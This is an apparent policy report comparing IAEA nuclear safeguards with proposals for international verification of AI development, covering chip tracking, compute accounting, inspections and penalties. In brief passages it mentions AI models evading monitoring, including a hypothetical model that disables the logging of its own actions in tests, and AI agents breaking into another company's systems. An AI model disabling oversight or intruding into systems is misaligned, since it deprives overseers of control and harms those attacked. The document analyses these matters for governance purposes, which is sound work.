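Safeguards inspectors could account for all the nuclear material at a plant even if its operators did not know how it might fail. The agency's safety standards address that problem by calling on operators to work out in advance how their plant would behave if, for example, a pump broke or the power went out, and to show that it would remain safe. These standards are closer to a duty to understand an AI system than anything in safeguards is.

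Nuclear accidents strengthen the parallel. In 1983, engineers testing a reactor in Soviet Lithuania discovered that lowering the control rods to shut it down could briefly increase its power. Chernobyl had reactors of the same type, but the designers had not corrected the flaw there by April 1986, and the operators who pressed the shutdown button during the accident did not know of the danger.

TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima plant in Japan, calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the site. Its managers asked for more study and did not raise the plant's defences. In March 2011, a wave of 14 to 15 metres flooded the plant and disabled its backup power, and three reactors melted down. In both cases, somebody had found the warning years earlier. Similarly, an OpenAI team noticed the message board in May 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

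The IAEA had little power to make anyone act on such warnings, and it has little more now. Its safety standards bind its own operations and the projects it assists, but states otherwise decide whether to adopt them. Its expert teams review a plant or a national regulator only when the government invites them. One such team reviewed Japan's regulator in 2007 and could only make recommendations.

States negotiated the Convention on Nuclear Safety after Chernobyl. Its members must report on the safety of their own plants and answer questions from other members, normally every three years. The convention has no penalties. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required members to upgrade older plants. Other members resisted, and in 2015 all the members settled for a declaration with no legal force.

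It is hard to tell how much this voluntary system has achieved. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* credits the IAEA with helping to prevent another accident on the scale of Chernobyl. Fukushima received the same top rating on the international accident scale, although it released much less radioactivity. National regulators, which can refuse a licence or shut a plant, probably deserve more of the credit than peer review.

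The IAEA's safety work depends on states' consent, which limits the work but also helps it continue in a crisis. When war broke out in Iran in 2026, the IAEA (2026) activated its emergency centre and put a regional radiation-monitoring network on alert. After a drone strike in May damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates, Director General Rafael Grossi briefed the IAEA's Board of Governors in early June, according to his statement to the Board a few days later. States have a strong reason to share information about radiation, because an accident could harm them and their neighbours, but less reason to reveal where they keep enriched uranium.

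The safety programme is therefore the better guide to what an AI body should ask about, but it offers little guidance on how to punish neglect. A state could fill that gap by writing an international safety standard into its licensing rules, so that its own regulator would enforce it. Nuclear regulators would still have an advantage, because they can check an operator's analysis against well-tested physics and decades of operating records. AI regulators have no comparable theory of why a model behaves as it does.

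### What inspectors missed in Iraq and Syria

Throughout the 1980s, Iraq belonged to the NPT and had a safeguards agreement. Inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material where it should have been. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same centre.

The IAEA discovered the scale of this work only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. The inspectors then dismantled the programme. Before the war, they had followed their rules, but those rules directed them to declared material. In response, the Board approved the model for the Additional Protocol in 1997.

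In 2003, inspectors were right about Iraq, but the United States did not accept their findings. On 7 March, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and they found no such programme either.

*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), published by the British think tank Chatham House, calls the agency's safeguards "extraordinarily successful" apart from the failure in Iraq in the late 1980s. Detection also failed in Syria. According to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe*, a building in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor became public knowledge only after Israel bombed it in 2007.

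Evidence that emerged much later suggests that the inspectors had missed a large project. After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government gave the IAEA access to the site and to other suspected locations. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, reported that the agency found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, mostly in fuel rods. That is more than seven significant quantities. The EU (2026) said the agency had confirmed a reactor under construction, a factory that made its fuel and a place to store the fuel, none of which Assad's government had declared.

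In 2011, after the IAEA had learned of the site, its Board declared Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council, which did nothing. The case remained open until 9 September 2026, when the Board agreed without objection that Syria was no longer in non-compliance.

*Syria* (Farrey, 2026), the British statement to the Board, presented the outcome as proof that the system can resolve even very old problems when a state cooperates. But Syria began to cooperate only after a change of government, and Israel had already destroyed the reactor. The agency's persistence still helped, because its unanswered questions gave the new government a list of things to explain. The uranium is now under safeguards.

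### How North Korea kept its weapons programme

In North Korea, the IAEA detected a false declaration long before the country had a working bomb. The government told inspectors in 1992 that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained less than 100 grams. The inspectors' samples contained particles of different ages, which indicated that the government had separated plutonium several times and might have more than it admitted.

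The agency asked to inspect two sites that might hold waste from the work. North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which urged it to comply but imposed no sanctions.

The United States then negotiated an agreement in 1994 under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new power reactors. Inspectors monitored the frozen sites for eight years. The agreement collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, again announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after the test.

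The early detection still helped, because it led to negotiations that delayed the plutonium programme. But a state was able to leave the treaty with its reactor, its fuel and the expertise it had gained as a member. A state that withdrew from an AI agreement could similarly keep its chips and any models it had trained.

### Iran up to 2025

Iran's case is the best evidence that a finding can lead to effective pressure. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites, which inspectors then investigated. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. When Iran did not stop enriching uranium, the council adopted a series of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

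In 2015, Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme and accept extensive inspections if they lifted sanctions. Brundage notes that the agreement aimed to keep Iran's "breakout time" at about a year. Breakout time is how long a state would need to make a bomb, or enough material for one, after deciding to do so. A long breakout time gives other countries a chance to negotiate after inspectors raise the alarm.

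The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year and later stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Wasil takes this as a warning that a change of leadership in one major country can undo an agreement that inspectors are successfully monitoring.

On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in almost 20 years. According to Reuters' *IAEA board declares Iran in breach of non-proliferation duties, diplomats say* (2025), the resolution cited Iran's repeated failure since 2019 to cooperate fully with an investigation into undeclared nuclear material at several undeclared places. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined the attack.

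The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known operating enrichment plants. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90 per cent suitable for weapons. This contains up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors have not been able to verify what happened to the uranium.

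### Inspectors' access to Iran since the strikes

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June 2025 under a new law, citing safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. The next day, Grossi told the IAEA's Board that the attacks had led to a complete suspension of inspections. In November, he told the Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but not to the bombed ones.

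The Security Council's earlier sanctions came back into force that September, and inspectors' access worsened after a new war began on 28 February 2026. On behalf of Britain, France, Germany and the United States, Farrey (2026) told the Board in September that inspectors had been unable to enter any declared nuclear facility since June (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*). The IAEA therefore could not verify that Iran had diverted no material.

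The Board repeatedly delayed reporting its 2025 finding to give Iran more time, although the statute required it to report. It reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to three, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight countries abstaining. Russia and China, which can veto new sanctions, joined Iran in a statement that the decision had no legal basis and would politicise a technical matter.

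The referral has not restored access. In October, Grossi urged Iran at a Security Council meeting to admit inspectors immediately (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). On 13 November, the agency told its members that it still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). On 19 November, Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that the only site inspectors had visited in the latest quarter was the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

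Iran disputes that it is at fault. Its ambassador to the IAEA said the strikes had made it impossible to access the damaged sites safely. In November, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, but that it would resume full safeguards when conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The four Western governments reply that no technical obstacle remains and that a state cannot suspend its safeguards obligations. Grossi has supported both points.

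Before June 2025, the IAEA had detected most of what mattered in Iran. Its inspectors had found uranium traces at undeclared sites and measured the declared stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram. The Board then delayed its formal response, while Israel and the United States acted without it and attacked Iran's enrichment plants. The attacks damaged the plants but also ended the inspections, so the IAEA now knows less about the uranium Iran already had than it did before.

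Brundage, who favours an IAEA for AI, argues that the agency had broad access to Iran and a reputation for accuracy when the bombing began. He therefore doubts that good inspections alone could prevent a crisis over AI. He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran enriched but could not tell whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb. American and Israeli officials apparently disagreed about whether they had.

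### Chemical weapons in Syria and Ukraine

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has stronger formal inspection powers than the IAEA. A member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state with as little as 12 hours' notice, but no state did so in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that accuses another needs confidence in its evidence and may face a challenge in return.

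Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the OPCW oversaw their removal and destruction. Investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had kept using chemical weapons. OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia, an ally of Assad, protected Syria from tougher measures in the Security Council.

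According to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*, inspectors had long suspected that Syria's declaration was incomplete, and the new government is now helping the OPCW dispose of weapons that Assad's government stockpiled. The OPCW therefore did not find everything Syria had hidden, and the Security Council failed to act on the violations that investigators did establish.

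Enforcement is even harder when the accused state is a permanent member of the Security Council. According to Wasil, the American government concluded in 2024 that Russia had attacked Ukrainian soldiers with chemical weapons, and imposed its own sanctions. Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council in a 2023 vote. As of November 2024, Wasil reported, the OPCW had not opened an official investigation into the alleged violations. At Ukraine's request, it tested samples from the front line and confirmed that they contained riot-control gas, which the convention bans in warfare, but this work was not designed to establish who had used it.

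### Which nuclear tools would work for AI

Krawec examines the IAEA's methods one at a time, setting aside the question of whether the world needs an IAEA for AI. She lists 24 verification tools and looks for an equivalent of each in AI development or computing hardware. She then considers how hard each equivalent would be to build, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could start.

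Of the three tools she discusses in detail, the IAEA's database of public information is the easiest to copy. It collects news, research papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software labels each item by country and facility, and analysts check the results. Independent researchers could build a similar database of model releases, safety incidents and chip shipments without permission from any company or government.

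Voluntary reporting is somewhat harder. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for instance about exports of uranium ore. AI companies already publish some information about new models, and Krawec suggests they could add incident reports and the results of attempts to break their safeguards. Such reporting depends on the companies' goodwill, though she thinks the prospect of stricter laws might persuade them.

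The third tool is the itemised list of nuclear material. For AI, companies would confidentially declare all the hardware in their data centres, including chips, memory and networking equipment. Krawec rates this the least feasible of the three because it needs a central body with the authority to demand the lists.

Her ratings show a difficulty in copying the IAEA. The compulsory inventory is the tool closest to the core of safeguards, but it is also the one that could not start without a new institution. The two easier tools would mostly gather information that companies have chosen to release, though they could still expose inconsistencies. For example, if a developer states that it has never seen its model try to avoid monitoring, but one of its researchers describes such a case at a conference, an analyst with both statements on file could ask the developer to explain.

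None of the three tools measures understanding. An AI inspector would face something closer to the "last mile" problem. Brundage gives the example of a company that quietly disables an important safety feature because it slows down automated research, a decision an inspector could miss even if they knew the location of every chip.

### The objection that AI is software

Afina and Lewis reject the nuclear analogy on physical grounds. A bomb requires materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and can reveal a secret programme even in tiny traces, so the weapons can be controlled by controlling the materials. AI is mostly software with a vast range of uses, and they doubt that anyone could contain it, especially when developers publish their models. They prefer staged approval of products, as with new medicines, and an international scientific panel like the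 one on climate change.

Belfield's answer is to control the chips instead of the software, with chips playing the role that enriched uranium plays in nuclear safeguards. Brundage thinks the chip supply would be easier to monitor than nuclear material. He points out that nine countries have nuclear weapons, but there is only one TSMC and one ASML, the Dutch company whose machines TSMC relies on.

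The reply works well for the training of new frontier models, as long as that requires large clusters, but it helps little once a model exists. An accountant can detect diverted plutonium because less remains at the plant, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the inventory still balances. Such accounting already cannot track the copies of a model that anyone can download.

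Chips also reveal less about their owner than weapons-grade uranium does. A state with an undeclared stock of uranium enriched to 90 per cent has very few innocent explanations for it, but a careful developer and a careless one may own the same chips. AI has no agreed equivalent of the significant quantity either. The physics of a bomb determines approximately how much plutonium it needs, while researchers' proposed thresholds for dangerous training runs differ by a factor of 100,000.

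Private companies lead AI development, but that need not rule out international inspection. Private firms run many nuclear plants and most chemical plants, and inspectors enter them because governments have agreed to provide access. The greater difference between AI and nuclear technology is in who employs the experts. Governments built the first nuclear weapons and employed the people who understood them, whereas many of the people best able to judge an AI company's work are employed by that company or its rivals.

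Disagreement about the danger is a more serious obstacle. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had left little doubt about what nuclear weapons could do when states founded the IAEA in 1957. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic or existential risk. That claim is harder to defend for cyberattacks now that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems and OpenAI has rated one of its models "Critical" for cybersecurity. People still disagree about whether AI could threaten humanity's survival, and states that disagree about this will probably also disagree about how much intrusion to accept.

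The analogy is also weakest for the United States and China, where an AI agreement would matter most. The IAEA's strictest inspections apply to countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, while the United States and China choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI body that inspected the leading developers in both countries would need a kind of access that neither has granted the IAEA.

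An AI version of the IAEA would also have to work much faster. Brundage suggests that the AI equivalent of breakout time might be months but could conceivably be hours or even seconds, and says nobody knows yet. The IAEA's Board took almost 15 months to report Iran to the Security Council after finding it in non-compliance. In less than three months of 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in tests, and released GPT-6.2 Astra.

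## How could an international body detect undeclared or non-compliant AI development?

IAEA inspectors start from a state's declaration and look for anything false or missing. An AI inspectorate could likewise check the AI development that companies and states report and search for unreported development. Its inspectors would mostly track AI chips, because training a frontier model usually requires running thousands of them for months.

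### Schemes for monitoring chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early scheme for checking whether anyone had trained a large model in breach of agreed rules. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. Developers would keep records that could prove to an inspector how they had produced those weights. Governments would also monitor the supply of chips, so that nobody could accumulate a large untracked stock. The scheme would not affect consumer devices and aims to keep developers' models and data private.

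Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every chip. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, and a prohibited training run left snapshots on 1,000 of them. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one snapshot.

Two years later, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapted a framework from the IAEA. They divide the inspectors' work into four checks:

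- The developer trained and used its declared models in the way it reported.
- Those models have the properties that the rules require.
- Known data centres did no other large-scale AI work.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre.

A determined violator would exploit the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false training records but only 40 per cent of hidden data centres, better checks on training records would add little protection.

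Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually have six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three rely on equipment: security features in chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Much of the equipment does not exist yet or still needs serious testing.

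*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a register of chip locations, and six include satellite images. For example, a 2025 proposal by Harack and colleagues combines inspectors with tamper-proof cameras, devices in and beside the chips, visits to chip factories, and interviews. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted the same year would use nearly all of these methods and strictly limit training.

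The methods differ in how much they reveal, how intrusive they are and how close they are to use:

| Method | What it can show | Intrusiveness | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Who bought how many chips | Low to moderate | Partial records in use; an international register only on paper |
| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centres are and roughly how big | Low | Researchers use them; treaty monitoring only on paper |
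| On-site inspection | Which chips are present and whether anyone has tampered with them | High | On paper for an international AI body |
| Security features in chips | What software a chip ran | High, unless the data stay encrypted | Basic versions on sale; use for confidential tests at the pilot stage |
| Devices beside chips | Whether activity matches the declaration | Moderate to high | Research and early designs |
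| Training records | How a developer made a declared model | High | Companies keep records; checks by treaty inspectors only on paper |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Moderate to high | An international programme only on paper, but needs little new technology |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, and sometimes intentions | Very high | In use by individual states |

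### Finding the chips

Chips are easiest to track while companies are making them. Production depends on ASML and TSMC. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could record each new AI chip and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre.

The chips already in use are harder to account for. Using public sources, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. It located the buildings housing just 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large, visible sites. A government could find many more by demanding sales records.

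Even a chip register that was 99.9 per cent complete could miss two clusters of 10,000 chips, since each would be only 0.05 per cent of the world's total. Smuggling also makes the records less reliable. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 a chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips.

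Satellites can help detect large data centres, which need a lot of cooling equipment that is visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite surveillance is reliable for sites that use more than 10 megawatts of power, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and may fail for smaller ones. Records of electricity use can point to further sites, but many other businesses also use a lot of power, and neither these records nor satellite images show what the chips are doing.

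For that, inspectors would need access to the site or to equipment installed there. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. They could compare serial numbers with the register and look for signs of tampering.

### Checking what the chips did

Some security features that inspectors could use are already common in AI chips. One, called secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could then keep a record of the chip's work. Another, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without either seeing the other's data. The UK AI Security Institute has used versions of it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. Baker and colleagues expect capable attackers could break the current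 versions, so they would not yet rely on them to verify a treaty.

Separate devices have the advantage that inspectors can add them to existing chips, and rival states can examine them together before installation. A network tap copies the data that chips send each other, and software checks whether the traffic fits the declared work. Power sensors give a rougher indication of chip activity.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026) proposes a design that needs equipment only where a data centre connects to the outside world. The inspector would record a time and a "hash" for all data entering or leaving. A hash is a short code calculated from the data. It does not reveal the data, but altered data would produce a different code. If the inspector asked, the developer would have to show that its declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. The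 method is not meant to find undeclared chips, which would require other methods.

An inspector could check a declared training run by repeating part of it. The developer might provide the saved weights from step 50,000, the data it used next and its training code. The inspector would run 100 more steps and compare the result with the developer's weights from step 50,100. Small differences are normal because chips may do the same sums in a different order, but the developer would need to explain a large one. Repeating a few randomly chosen sections would take far less computing than repeating the whole run.

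This confirms how the developer made one model, but not that its other chips were idle, so inspectors would also have to account for computing time. Suppose a data centre runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. If the company declares 6 million for training and 2.7 million for serving customers, 300,000 are unexplained. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, that gap of about 3 per cent is enough for a training run of 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

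The gap might be a logging error. When findings are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation, and only later demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the cluster.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose this kind of accounting for whole companies. Each company would log its computing jobs, auditors would check the log, and the public would see how much compute went to each purpose. In their example, a slowdown cuts the share of compute used to make models more capable from 66 to 20 per cent. They argue that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to mislead the auditors. Six per cent of the compute in the data centre above would be enough for 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The disclosures could therefore reveal a large shift in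 a company's priorities but not rule out a single undeclared training run.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence

People can report things that no sensor would record, such as an order to leave a model out of a declaration. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple to start, but are unsure how well they would work. That depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to those responsible. Governments would also have to protect whistleblowers, including from their own state.

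A secret project is more likely to be reported if more people know about it. If 200 people know and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 87 per cent. With only 20 people, it falls to 18 per cent. AI systems already do a large share of the work at frontier developers, so future projects may have fewer human witnesses.

Intelligence agencies can use human sources and intercepted communications to look for hidden sites without the host state's permission. This is the most adversarial method, and an agency may be unwilling to show other countries its evidence. An international body could still use a tip from an agency to decide where to ask for an inspection.

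Combining methods can make up for the weakness of each. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 78 per cent. But a government that frightens potential whistleblowers will probably also frighten the people inspectors interview, so the combined chance would be lower.

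### Why compute thresholds age

Most of these schemes work best when a dangerous model requires a very large training run. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Many had used considerably fewer. Outsiders had generally estimated higher numbers.

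The figure matters because Belfield described 10²⁶ as an emerging standard threshold. Anthropic called it a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that using this threshold alone could miss capable models. He said the threshold had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵, the level at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

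Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in compute needs, and at that rate a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about two years of progress.

The same progress also makes detection harder. A cluster of 10,000 H100s is about the smallest that satellites can reliably find. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, it can perform 10²⁶ operations in four months. After two more years of progress at the same rate, about 1,100 of those chips could train an equally capable model in the same time. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden data centres is the part of verification that will fail first. Tracking new chips and monitoring known sites would work for longer because inspectors can follow each chip individually, though the cost would rise as the rules covered more sites.

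On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Kaplan's disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more. The disclosure therefore does not show that every frontier model can be trained with little compute. Nesov added that the consequences depend on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require.

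Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to oversee the newest models, so that people can understand them and prepare defences before similar models spread. They do not expect compute limits to hold back any particular ability forever. A threshold that works for three years could still be useful if governments and developers used the time well.

### The extra access that a duty to understand would require

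The methods above verify quantities, locations and records, but not whether a developer understands its models. Baker and colleagues' scheme can also check a declared model against a test the rules require, but they treat choosing good tests as a separate, unsolved problem.

Consider again the imaginary company Brandt, whose model switched off the software recording its actions in 6 of 2,000 tests. Technical verification could confirm that Brandt trained the model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and ran the tests it reported. To judge whether Brandt had explained the behaviour, an inspector would need to:

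- read the full records of the six failures, including the model's written reasoning;
- examine earlier saved versions of the model and the rewards used in training, to find out when and why the behaviour began;
- run new tests and study the model's internal workings;
- talk to the researchers who investigated it and the managers who decided when to stop.

The inspector would also need access while training was under way, as embedded evaluators may have, and to models that Brandt used only internally.

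Some of this access would require little extra work. A developer that regularly saves copies of its weights so that inspectors can confirm a training run would also have the copies needed to trace a behaviour to its origin. Interviews would be a larger step, because inspectors would ask about doubts and disagreements as well as facts.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out three figures that outside evaluators could monitor: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company uses its compute. Only the oversight figure is closely related to how well a company understands its systems. A company might monitor everything its agents do and still be unable to explain their behavior, but it would be much less likely to explain it without monitoring.

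Pachocki has suggested tying limits on models to understanding. As Kaplan describes the idea, each company would commit not to cross a certain limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. The limits would be based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower average loss means better predictions. For example, if the model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, the loss for that word is 3 bits, and at one in four it is 2 bits.

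An inspector could measure loss by running the model on text its developer had not seen. But loss does not reflect what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, such as how to write better code. Kaplan considers loss a useful research tool with drawbacks that a complete system of limits would have to address. The milestones for understanding would be even harder to verify, because inspectors would face all the measurement problems that planted flaws and prediction tests are meant to solve.

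### Protecting secrets during an inspection

Inspectors would learn most from access to an AI company's model weights, training code and data, but these are among its most valuable secrets and could also help a rival most. Some of the inspectors might come from competing countries. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification under their agreement could leak sensitive information.

Disclosing the locations of data centres is a smaller problem. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and nobody could learn how to build a better model from a list of data centres.

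For weights and code, the main proposed remedy is to run the tests inside a small computing cluster that both sides have secured. The company puts in its model, the inspector puts in the tests, and only a brief result comes out. A model with a trillion weights of 8 bits each contains 8 trillion bits, while a thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 1,000. Nobody could rebuild the model from those answers, though they might still reveal something important about it.

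This works for rules with a clear pass or fail, but less well for a duty to understand AI systems, because an investigator often has to see one result before choosing the next test. Baker and colleagues say that AI agents or people could perhaps do such open-ended testing securely, but that using people would make confidentiality harder to protect. Interviews also put confidentiality at risk, because inspectors cannot forget what a researcher tells them. Anthropic's redactions of METR's November assessment reflected a milder form of the same problem.

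One compromise is jurisdictional certification, which would leave the most intrusive work to national regulators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a precedent, the Financial Action Task Force, whose members agree on common standards against money laundering and review each other's compliance. Foreign inspectors would see fewer secrets, but countries would have to trust each other's regulators.

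Verification equipment could also give its operators too much power. For example, some proposals would let an authority disable chips remotely. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action, and limiting the whole system to large-scale computing so that it does not reach ordinary users.

### Whether verification could work

Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reports that Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considers verification "practically impossible" in technical terms. His reasons are that the most advanced work may be secret and that AI has a vast number of users, has both civilian and military uses, spreads quickly and can be built into many other systems.

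Anthropic, which wants the world to have the option of a pause, conceded in June that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that AI's inputs have many ordinary uses. Countries would therefore struggle even to detect a violation, which Anthropic treats as a lower standard than verifying that everyone has stopped. It added that a developer that secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. It cited the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a success, but said such verification systems took decades to build and that AI would not allow as much time.

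Supporters of verification reply that chip manufacturing is highly concentrated. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) argues that nobody could enforce a pause without monitoring the chip supply chain, although he thinks China is unlikely to take part. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking new chips would now be technically enough to stop an undeclared project from acquiring them, because in the worst case governments could halt production at a handful of factories.

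The reply is strong for future chips, but it does not cover the millions already in use or most of Kozyulin's concerns about how people use finished models. Kozyulin's argument is weakest where it relies on the number of users, because an agreement on frontier training would cover only a few developers. The technical case for verification also leaves out much of the difficulty, since Koopmanschap and Barten do not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments already have substantial political will to cooperate.

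Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Without some means of verification, a company could not know whether its rivals had slowed or paused. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause would also have to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes, terms that better sensors would not determine.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed a research programme in 2026 to make verification more practical. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead a consortium with industry to build prototypes. The consortium would provide test equipment, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Two government research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would start their own programmes, and intelligence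 agencies would develop ways to monitor other states' compute without their help.

The Institute for Progress also wants the United States to prepare verification measures in its talks with China, and wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on the technology. It is cautious about slowing AI and chose policies it thinks would be worthwhile even if automated AI research proved less dangerous than people fear. Both countries could test a working data centre of this kind before either had to accept inspections of its own frontier developers.

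## What penalties would deter firms and states from neglect?

Even if inspectors could detect neglect, developers would still have a reason to neglect their systems when the gain was larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime this way in 1968, and the same calculation gives a rough idea of how large a penalty for AI developers would have to be.

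Suppose a company would earn an extra $500 million by skipping a three-month investigation and releasing its model early. If inspectors catch one such case in five, the fine must exceed $2.5 billion for skipping the investigation to lose the company money on average. If they catch half of all cases, a fine above $1 billion is enough. If they catch one in 50, the fine must exceed $25 billion.

Inspectors also have to prove neglect in court. If they detect one case in five but half of those cases fail in court, the company faces a one-in-ten chance of paying, and the fine needed to deter it doubles to $5 billion.

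Fining careful companies by mistake also weakens deterrence. If a careless company has a 20 per cent chance of a fine and a careful one has a 10 per cent chance, being careful lowers the risk by only ten percentage points, so the fine must again exceed $5 billion. If both face the same chance, no fine of any size gives them a reason to be careful. This is a serious problem for a rule requiring companies to understand their AI systems, because neglect is hard to tell from honest failure.

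### Fines in New York and the European Union

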